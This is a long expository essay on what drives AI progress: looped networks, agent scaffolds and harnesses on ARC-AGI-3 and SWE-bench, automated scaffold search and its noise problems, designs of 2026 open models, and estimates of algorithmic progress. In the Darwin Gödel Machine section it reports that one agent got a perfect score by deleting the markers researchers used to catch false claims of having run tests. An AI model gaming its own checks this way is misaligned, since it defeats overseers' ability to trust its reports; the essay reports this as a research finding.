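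A search that trains each candidate once can't reliably detect improvements smaller than the noise between training runs. It would keep a real improvement of a tenth of a point about 63 percent of the time, and an equally harmful change about 37 percent of the time. Ten such improvements might add up to a full point, but the search would collect them very slowly and pick up many harmful changes along the way.

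### A change that opens a new ability

Narang's and Zhao's teams mostly tested small changes to networks that could already do their tasks reasonably well. On Sudoku and mazes, the single-pass network scored zero, and adding loops raised the scores to 55 percent or more, a difference large enough to detect without 70 runs. Attention made a similar difference to TRM on mazes, where the version without it scored zero, though that version was better at Sudoku.

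Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such jumps. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, and some problems require more steps as they grow. Looping removes this limit. Language models can also get around it by writing out intermediate results, since each new token passes through the whole network again, but Wang and colleagues regard this as a crutch. *Mimir* (2026) has since applied the looped, two-level design to a text model with more than a billion weights.

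This is the best evidence here that a missing component can matter enormously. But the component can be written in a few lines of code, and even part of it helps. On ARC-AGI-1, just a second pass raised the score considerably. A search that scored candidates partly on such puzzles would have had a good chance of finding the component.

ARC Prize points out that HRM's outer loop closely resembles the earlier Universal Transformer, which Narang and colleagues could not get to work well on language even after 25 attempts. But in Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku experiments, a Universal Transformer did far better than a single-pass network. A search that scores designs only on tasks that current networks already do fairly well may discard a component that would let them do other tasks.

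## Experiments on the tools, memory and control code around a model

The repeated refinement that helped small networks solve ARC puzzles can also run outside a network. A short program prompts a trained language model for an answer, tests it, and sends back any errors with a request for a better answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes such "refinement loops" as the defining theme of the 2025 competition. Some of them used commercial models without changing the models' weights.

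The question of design therefore also applies outside the network. An agent is a language model whose scaffold lets it act over many steps. Besides tools and memory, the scaffold may include checks on the model's work and rules about which text it receives. Like the parts of a transformer, any of these may be essential, useless, or useful only in combination with others.

### One agent loop, step by step

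Suppose that a coding agent has to repair a program that crashes on empty files.

1. The scaffold assembles the text that the model will read, called the context. It contains instructions, a description of the bug and a record of the work so far.
2. The model reads the context, reasons in writing, and ends with a command, such as one that searches the code for the function that opens files.
3. The scaffold runs the command and captures the output, since the model itself can only produce text.
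4. The scaffold adds the command and its output to the record. If the record has grown too long for the model to read, the scaffold must shorten it somehow.
5. The scaffold decides whether to stop, perhaps because the tests pass, the model has declared the job finished or the money has run out. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The weights stay the same throughout, and the model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the scaffold preserves it. A scaffold that throws away the model's earlier reasoning makes it work out the problem again at every step. This small programming choice can change a test result enormously.

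### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, consists of simple games with no stated rules or goal. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline, and an agent that completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline gets 100 percent. ARC Prize calls the scaffold used in these tests a harness.

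In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 7.8 percent on the unpublished games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier record. On the published games, these changes raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the amount of text the model wrote to a sixth.

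The same model did much better with Schema, a more ambitious scaffold that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan.

| Scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the published games |
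|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure calls for caution because Zeng and colleagues reported it themselves, anyone could study the published games while designing a scaffold, and they reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. But none of this is likely to explain a gap of 57 points. A scaffold can also fail to help at all. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 percent on one game, but on another the model scored zero with or without it.

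The clearest comparison is ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, because one organisation ran both conditions on unpublished games. It reports results for OpenAI's next flagship model with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

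| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. The better memory also lowered the cost of the runs, from between $26,098 and $49,791 in the Standard harness to between $17,332 and $23,457 with the Provider Adapter. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it worked about 3.7 times faster and used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

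ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the context management its maker built for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7. The new model therefore added about 55 points, and better context management added another 37.

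Neither number measures the model alone, since even the Standard harness supplies a notebook. The higher figure seems more relevant to how complex an intelligent system must be, because a memory is a legitimate part of the design and this one adds very little to the design's length. But the 37-point gap does not show that every model needs this kind of memory, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. Taking that reasoning away resembles erasing HRM's high-level state after training. A model trained to rely on its own notes might lose much less.

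The companies partly disagreed about whether the comparison was fair. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard set-up, saying it kept provider-specific settings out of the comparison, while critics asked whether an older interface had denied OpenAI's models features that rival models already had. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list does not give a harness for each score. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95 percent, which is close to Astra's result with the Provider Adapter, so the newer scores probably come from similar conditions. If so, we can't use them to determine whether the newer models depend less on context management than Astra did.

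### How small a scaffold can be

Experience with coding agents suggests that agents do not need elaborate scaffolds, despite Schema's success. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from public Python projects, and an agent solves one if its repair passes the project's tests. SWE-agent, built by the team that created the benchmark, had special tools for viewing, searching and editing files. In 2025 the same team released mini-SWE-agent, whose central class has about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model one tool, the ordinary command line, and adds every command and its output to a single growing record.

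With Claude Sonnet 4, the minimal agent repaired about 65 percent of the bugs and the full SWE-agent about 67 percent, a difference well within sampling error for 500 tasks. With Gemini 3 Pro, released later that year, the minimal agent repaired 74 percent. Counted the same way as the 500-line GPT, the minimal agent's 100 lines come to 32,000 bits. This code depends on a lot of existing software, since the command line gives access to every program on the computer, but human programmers have that software too.

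The benchmark has well-known faults. Some of its tests reject correct repairs, and models may have been trained on the published repairs. These faults make the absolute scores untrustworthy, but they affect a comparison of two scaffolds around the same model less, because the model's training and the faulty tests are the same for both. The benchmark may still understate the value of the more elaborate scaffold, since a model that has memorized a repair hardly needs a good one.

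Something similar happened in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, where entrants had to use much weaker models. ARC Prize reports that one of the three winners of its first milestone prize had added components to an official template. The entry's top-scoring run used a setting that switched all of those components off. The entrant also found that scores on the published games did not reliably predict the official ranking, so anyone using those scores to choose components might easily have kept the wrong ones.

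### Automated searches for scaffolds

People designed all the scaffolds described so far. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune had a language model design them instead, in line with Clune's wider programme of letting algorithms design AI. Their "meta agent", which ran on GPT-4, wrote each new scaffold as Python code. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, then used the scaffold to answer test questions. The system stored the code and its score in an archive, showed the archive to the meta agent, and prompted it to write a new and better scaffold.

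The best scaffolds beat the strongest hand-designed one by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a mathematics test. Gains on tests of science and general knowledge were much smaller. Gideoni and colleagues put the cost of a typical run, which evaluates about 50 scaffolds, at $300. A scaffold can be any program, so the search space was almost unrestricted, but people supplied the two models, the questions, and a starting archive that already contained well-known methods such as asking a model to reason in steps or criticise its own answer.

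In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues published in 2025, a coding agent is both the designer and the thing being designed. The system is named after an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are as impractical here as in Hutter's algorithm, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. The agent examines a record of its failures, edits its own scaffold, and then attempts a set of programming tasks. Because editing a scaffold is a programming task, an agent that gets better at the test may also get better at improving itself.

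The system started with a simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 rounds, its score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a programming test in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure that produced several repairs and chose between them. The improved agent also did better than the original when the researchers ran it with other models, so at least some of the gains did not depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

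A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, or $275 per round. The 30-point gain is far too large to be luck, because the standard error of a score near 50 percent on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points. Its practical value is less clear, because a minimal hand-written scaffold around Claude Sonnet 4, which came out within days of the paper, scored higher than the evolved scaffold around the older model, though the minimal scaffold was tested on the full set of tasks rather than on 200.

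This search also kept every agent that could still edit code, even those that scored below their parents, and could build on any of them later. It therefore avoided the greedy rule that held back the agent in the ten-week study. A version that always built on its latest agent made far less progress.

People had still fixed the language model, the tasks, the starting agent and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. People also had to guard the score against cheating. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

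Follow-up work in 2026 lets search change more of the system. Xiong, Hu and Clune had a language model design the memory that agents use to learn from experience. In *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, the system can rewrite the procedure that proposes changes as well as the agent that does the tasks. Gideoni and colleagues doubt that this line of work is as open-ended as its advocates suggest. The search can in theory write any program, but people typically still choose how to formulate the problem and score solutions. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments on mathematical bounds, those choices mattered more than the search algorithm.

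### When noise picks the winner

Gideoni and colleagues also tested scaffold search on the AIME mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. They compared three methods of designing scaffolds: Hu, Lu and Clune's search, ShinkaEvolve, and plain sampling. Plain sampling, the simplest method in the mathematical experiments, was limited here to 50 scaffolds. The researchers used the 2024 competition to select each method's best scaffold and the 2025 competition to test it.

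They compared the results with majority voting, an old method that takes a few lines of code. The scaffold sends the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. This works when correct attempts give the same answer and wrong attempts give many different ones, so the right answer can be the most common even if the model produces it less than half the time.

All three searches did worse than majority voting on the 2025 questions. Their accuracy dropped by more than 10 points between the two years, while majority voting's dropped by about 5. The 2025 competition was probably harder, but that cannot explain why the scaffolds found by search lost twice as much accuracy.

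The better explanation is noise. During the searches, each scaffold attempted the 30 questions only three times. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 attempts at each question to reduce the standard deviation of the accuracy to half a point. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts the standard deviation is about

0.5 × √(60 / 3) ≈ 2.2 points

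If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the luckiest would appear about 5 points better than it was. Adding the 5 points that voting lost gives roughly the drop the researchers observed. When they ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, the accuracies were lower than the searches had reported. A single run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a run of the scaffold from plain sampling, so the elaborate search had no advantage.

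Testing every scaffold with sixty attempts would cost more than twenty times as much as using the usual three. Gideoni and colleagues instead propose an "evaluation cascade", in which every scaffold gets a short test and only the best fifth get a longer one. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every scaffold the longer test.

Gideoni and colleagues also change how the search compares the finalists. They rank each scaffold by the probability that one run of it would beat one run of every rival, which they call the probability of dominance. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20 percent, and another scores 12 percent nine times out of ten and 100 percent the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8 percent, but the first ranks higher because it wins nine comparisons in ten. This ranking suits anyone who needs reliable results, but someone who will run the scaffold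 thousands of times might reasonably prefer the higher average.

With both changes, plain sampling found a scaffold that beat all those chosen without them and did about as well as a majority vote of ten, so the search only matched a method that people already had. Mathematics questions may be an unfavourable case, since a scaffold can do little except ask again and compare the answers. Repairing software leaves more room for better tools, which may be why the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains were so much larger than the noise. Gideoni and colleagues cite work by El, Yuksekgonul and Zou showing that typical scaffolds found by search cost a lot to run for each correct answer.

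### What better models replace

A scaffold component often does something that the model does badly, so a better model may not need it. Schema's designers had to tell a model to write down a game's rules, test them and plan with them. Astra did much of this without such instructions. In ARC Prize's own harnesses, it summarised the games in a compact notation it invented as it played, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next.

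ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model execute its own code. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, model the rules, search for moves and make plans. In a maze with guards, it started with a program to find paths, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against the game. In effect, the model built a scaffold for each game, so people no longer had to design these components and no outer search had to test hundreds of alternatives in advance.

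But even Astra did far better when the harness preserved its reasoning. Components that contain a strategy seem to be the easiest for models to replace, because a good enough model can work out its own. It still cannot recover information that the harness has deleted, or run a program without something to run it on. Components that preserve information or run code may even become more valuable as models improve. A place to run code is of little use to a model that cannot write working programs, but it let Astra write small software libraries for the longer games.

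Better tools also helped Astra to control physical robot arms. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to develop tools that let Astra adjust the speed of movements and send several commands in one response. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. Ten attempts are few, but if the tools had no effect on the success rate, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

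## Deployed models: which parts they use and who found them

A component that helps in a small experiment may fail in a large model, as HybridNorm did at 3 billion weights. Companies that train far larger models have a strong reason to leave out parts that do nothing, so their designs are evidence about which combinations work at full scale. This evidence is imperfect because few companies can afford to train a second full-size model to test whether they needed a particular part.

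OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their leading models mostly secret, so most public information about designs comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates that its largest model trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. If the closed models had an important secret component, it gave them a lead of only a few months on the tests DeepSeek chose.

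### What the models of late 2026 share

The researcher Sebastian Raschka collects diagrams and fact sheets of open models in *LLM Architecture Gallery*. It has 29 entries dated between September and 23 November 2026. All 29 models use attention in at least some layers, and 24 use a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts replaces the single two-layer network in a transformer block with many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them, or 3.7 percent, for any one token. It can therefore store a great deal without a proportional amount of computation.

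The models differ most in how they limit the cost of attention on long texts.

| Method | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most layers see only nearby text | 12 | Muse Spark Open (Meta): 46 local layers, 16 full |
| Layers compress earlier tokens or select a few of them (sparse attention) | 9 | Mistral Large 4: all 72 layers select up to 2,048 tokens |
| Most layers use linear attention or a similar fixed-size memory | 5 | Ling 3.1 Flash: 63 linear layers, 9 full |
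| Linear and sparse attention together | 1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 69 linear layers, 24 sparse |
| Full attention in every layer | 2 | Nanbeige 4.3 33B: 52 full layers |

The models also differ in how they represent word order. Many rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, some do this only in their local layers, and Kimi K3 does not explicitly encode position. This variety fits the ablation experiments, in which many sensible arrangements performed about equally well. It is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the models also differ in size and training data.

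Three of the 29 models run some of their layers more than once. GLM-5.4 has 78 layers and passes each token through the middle 28 twice, which makes 106 layer passes in total. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times, and a small NVIDIA model repeats a block of 20. Reusing layers also helped the small networks that solved Sudoku and ARC puzzles, although Narang's team could not make it work well for language in 2021. So one failed set of trials, even a careful one, was a poor reason to discard the component permanently.

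### Simpler or more intricate?

The basic design has changed little in seven years. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka lists some of the parts replaced between GPT-2 in 2019 and the models of 2025. The newer models use a different encoding of position, a more efficient form of attention and a new activation function. He asks whether researchers have made groundbreaking changes or have mostly refined the same foundations.

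But the largest models became more complex during 2026. Kimi K2.5, released in January, used one kind of attention in all 61 layers. Kimi K3, released in July, combined two kinds, compressed the inputs to its experts and replaced ordinary skip connections with a more elaborate system. MiniMax, another Chinese company, chose not to use the newer kinds of attention in February, adopted sparse attention for 57 of 60 layers in June, and used it in all 60 by October.

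DeepSeek-V4 shows how detailed these designs can be. It keeps the transformer outline, the mixture of experts and a component that predicts several tokens ahead, all from its predecessor. It adds two kinds of compressed attention, a different learning rule for most of its weights, and a new form of skip connection. The new connection keeps several parallel versions of a layer's input and updates them by

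X′ = B X + C F(A X)

Here F is the layer, A combines the versions into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the versions with one another. With a single version and A = B = C = 1, this is the ordinary skip connection.

An earlier form of the idea often became unstable in models with many layers. If B enlarged the signal by only 5 percent each time, 61 repetitions would make it about 20 times larger. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring that B have no negative numbers and that each row and column add up to 1, so B cannot enlarge the signal. The people who repaired the idea could work out what had gone wrong, whereas a search that tried the unstable version and reverted it would have lost the idea.

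Most of the added parts reduce the computation or memory a model needs. With a million tokens of text, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs 27 percent as much computation per new token as the previous version, and 10 percent as much memory for earlier tokens. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of a 48-billion-weight model from the year before, and says nearly all of its changes make existing parts more efficient. The exception is the new skip connections, called attention residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on earlier layers. They improve the results slightly and add about 4 percent to the cost of training.

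Zhao and colleagues found that attention residuals made their much smaller models worse, but Kimi K3 and at least one model from another company now use a version that groups the layers into blocks. A search that relied on the smaller models would have rejected a technique that two companies later adopted.

DeepSeek's engineers say they kept many already tested components and tricks to reduce risk, which made the architecture "relatively complex", and they plan to reduce it to its essentials. The complexity of a deployed design is therefore only an upper limit on what its performance requires. Some 2026 models still have plain designs. Nanbeige 4.3 33B has 52 layers of the same ordinary kind. Raschka attributes the gains of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model with no new kind of block, mainly to training after the initial stage.

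The gallery is a secondary source and contains some mistakes. Raschka added missing labels to 14 diagrams on 9 November (*LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, 2026). Such errors could make a fact sheet wrong about one component, but they are unlikely to change the broad pattern.

### Nielsen's thousand lines

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen doubted that anyone would ever implement artificial intelligence in a thousand lines of code. People dispute whether current models are intelligent by his standard, but one can still ask how long a program must be to produce a model like today's.

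The core algorithm is short. Karpathy's programs implement a basic GPT and its training loop in 200 to 600 lines, and DeepSeek's public code for running the network of V3, the predecessor of V4, has roughly 800 lines, excluding some special arithmetic routines. If the design of DeepSeek-V4 amounts to a 500-line GPT plus a dozen components of 100 lines each, it takes 1,700 lines, or 544,000 bits by the earlier method of counting. That exceeds Nielsen's limit, but writing the code much more compactly and removing several unnecessary components might bring it below a thousand lines.

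But the algorithm alone produces very little. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens of text, which people had to collect, filter and mix. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions. Each specialist first imitated good examples and then learned from rewards, and a single final model learned to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. The rules for these stages are short, but the examples, tasks and grading programs are not. Because the examples, tasks and grading programs change what the model can do, a fair count has to include them as either program or data.

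Some code only makes the system faster, and an unlimited computer would not need it. For example, DeepSeek wrote routines that overlap computation with communication, and a system that stores parts of earlier conversations on disk. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes similar work at Moonshot. Moonshot also ran 51 million small virtual machines in which the model practised its tasks. These practice environments did more than make the system faster, because the model learned from them.

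So Nielsen's prediction holds easily for a complete production system, and no known thousand-line program would turn raw text into one. The prediction looks much less certain if the program can receive prepared data and training tasks from outside. The length of the algorithm would then no longer be a serious obstacle, so the main remaining doubt would be whether models of this kind can become generally intelligent at all.

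Nielsen expected general intelligence to require more than a single trick but less than endless detail. He recounts that the mathematician Jack Schwartz, after listening to a debate on AI in the 1980s, remarked that some of the promised developments might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen took this to mean that the field needed many simple, powerful ideas. Current architectures fit that description fairly well, though each seems to use closer to a dozen or two such ideas than a hundred.

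### Parts that people found

People found nearly all the main parts, and most were useful before anyone combined them into a modern language model. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation system that read a sentence one word at a time. The system had compressed the whole sentence into a memory of fixed size, and attention improved it by letting it look back at individual words. Skip connections became popular in 2015 because they made very deep image networks trainable. In 2017 the transformer combined attention with skip connections and dropped the word-by-word reading. Mixture of experts goes back to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton, and a sparse version for large language networks appeared in 2017.

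This history is a good example of partial credit, because the transformer's parts were useful before researchers combined them. Researchers still had to notice that parts developed for images and translation would work well together.

Human designers also relied on a good deal of trial and error. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, tested several variants of its two-layer network and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". DeepSeek also reports that it does not sufficiently understand why two of its methods for keeping training stable work. One of them limits the size of the values inside a layer of the type Shazeer tested. An engineer who keeps whatever works is running a small search by hand, so human design and search partly overlap.

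### Parts that search found

Automated search did contribute to Shazeer's layer. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le searched for activation functions by combining simple operations such as multiplication, exponentials and maxima, and scored each formula by training a small image network. Their best result, which they called Swish, was

Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−βx))

Swish, the function x · sigmoid(βx), behaves like a smoothed version of the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Other researchers had already proposed the same function with β = 1, so the automated search that found Swish partly rediscovered a human idea. Shazeer combined Swish with a gate, in which one set of numbers controls how much of another gets through, and called the result SwiGLU. DeepSeek-V4, IBM's Granite 4.1 and several other models in Raschka's gallery use SwiGLU.

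In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google found another activation function through Primer, a search for better transformers. The search started from a working transformer and used evolution to rearrange its basic operations. They attributed most of the improvement to squaring the output of the usual activation function and adding a small filter over neighbouring tokens inside attention. Nemotron-4 340B uses the squared activation, according to NVIDIA's technical report, and so does Nemotron 3 Nano 4B from March 2026, according to Raschka's gallery. Several models of late 2026 also have small filters over neighbouring tokens, though these may come more from research on linear attention than from Primer.

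Google has also reported using a learning rule found by search, called Lion, which Xiangning Chen and colleagues described in 2023. The search started from a standard learning rule, and people simplified the winning program by removing instructions that made no difference. Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses a running average of past corrections only to decide the direction. Chen and colleagues write that Google used it to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

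AlphaEvolve improved the code that runs a model but did not change the model's architecture. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that the system had found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications in one of the routines that train Gemini. The routine ran 23 percent faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The routine had therefore accounted for only about 5 percent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines, which Google said recovered an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources. Both savings are valuable at Google's size, but the company measured them itself, and neither changes what Gemini can learn from a given amount of training.

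In each case, people supplied either a good starting design or a short list of sensible operations, along with a score that was easy to compute. The parts that search found have improved products people use, but these improvements are small compared with attention or mixture of experts. This may be partly because most of these searches took place before language models could write good research code.

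### A few large gains

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that improved algorithms had made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the older method needs to reach the same result.

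They began with ablations on a small transformer. Most changes to the activation function, position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and learning rule saved less than a factor of two each. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads one token at a time, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped considerably.

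This was far short of 22,000, so the researchers tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained networks of between about 1.6 million and 29 million weights and fitted a curve to the loss that remained above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9. With C as the number of operations used in training, the curves were

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Early transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage keeps growing. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs about

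7.7 × 10^(−5) × C^0.33

times as much computation as a transformer trained with C operations.

| Operations used to train the transformer | Times as many needed for an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 63 |
| 10^20 | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 (a typical notable model in 2023) | 1,400 |

(The last figure differs slightly from the 1,309 that Gundlach and colleagues report, because the published constants are rounded.) Newer transformers had almost the same slope as early ones, so the later refinements gave roughly the same benefit at every size.

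The researchers divide the factor of 1,309 into two parts. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer gives 352. The remaining 3.7 comes from a correction in 2022 to the standard advice on model size, which had led developers to train models that were too large on too little text. Everything else in their reconstruction adds a factor of 2.6, for a total of 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

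log 1,309 / log 3,360 = 0.88

Two changes therefore account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's. Even if many small improvements made up the whole difference, the two large changes would account for about 72 percent of Ho's total.

The estimate is very uncertain because the curves extend about 100,000 times beyond the experiments. If the difference between the slopes were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held to the measured result at 10^16 operations. The two changes account for most of the gain in every version. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

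With this method, the measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Successive mixture-of-experts transformers appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared to an LSTM, but when compared to an ordinary transformer their gain stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero. The rates differ because the models have become larger and LSTMs scale less well.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models but suggests that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power. If so, the lack of progress in small models may be due to where researchers looked, and better methods for small models may still exist.

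The results are more encouraging for automated search than they first appear. A modern data-centre GPU performs roughly 10^17 operations in five minutes, the length of a trial in Karpathy's *autoresearch*. With that much compute, the formula gives the transformer an advantage of a factor of almost 30, which would be hard to miss. The search would still have to propose a complete enough transformer, and it would greatly underestimate how much the discovery helps at larger scales. It would also miss any idea that hurts small networks and helps only large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues consider such ideas possible.

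### Hanson and Yudkowsky on insights

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how AI would advance in a series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected progress to depend mostly on a few deep insights about the design of minds, which might allow one small project to move far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many modest innovations and accumulated knowledge, as in most of the economy, so that no single project would get very far ahead.

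Gundlach's results look like good evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how progress happens. One new architecture, the transformer, mattered more than all the small improvements of a decade, and a person can describe it in a few hundred lines. A company that had refined the LSTM instead would now be far behind.

Hanson's side can reasonably reply that the experiment replaces an LSTM with a transformer in one step, but researchers developed attention, skip connections and normalisation separately over several years. The apparent leap may therefore be partly the sum of smaller advances. The study also measures only the efficiency of the main training stage, leaving out training from rewards, improvements that keep large models stable, and most of the work on data, all of which could contain hundreds of modest innovations. Thousands of engineers also contributed to the huge growth in computing power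 that the transformer needed to show its full benefit.

Older evidence from other fields also favours Hanson. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. She found that algorithms tended to improve incrementally, following fairly smooth curves over periods of years. She also noted that the data were noisy and the choice of fields was probably optimistic.

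The record of language models supports Yudkowsky on the size of the insights, at least for training efficiency. Because Google published the transformer and its competitors soon used it too, the record supports Hanson on who benefits. We can't infer from this how many insights are still missing. The next large gain could come from another compact architecture, or from a long series of improvements to training that a study like Gundlach's would not count.

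### Laboratories' accounts of automated research

Some developers now say their models help improve themselves. When MiniMax released M2.7 in March 2026, it reported that the model had spent more than 100 rounds revising the scaffold around a coding agent, keeping the changes that helped and reverting the others. The company claimed a 30 percent improvement on its internal tests. Raschka's fact sheet shows that M2.7 kept the 62-layer architecture of the previous version. Ornith 1.5, released in August with what Raschka calls a self-improvement training recipe, uses the same architecture as an existing Qwen model from Alibaba. In both cases, the reported self-improvement involved training or the scaffold, and people designed the architecture.

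Efficiency figures need similar care, even when a company publishes its design. In its model card, Kimi credits a new architecture with making K3 about 2.5 times more efficient to scale than K2. In its announcement of the model, Kimi (2026) partly credits better training and data. Outsiders cannot separate these causes without training comparable models.

Laboratories with closed models also publish their own figures, such as the share of code that a model writes or the share of research tasks it completes. These show almost nothing about architecture. A model could write most of a company's code and run most of its experiments without inventing any component of the next model, or it could have invented an important one that the company keeps secret.
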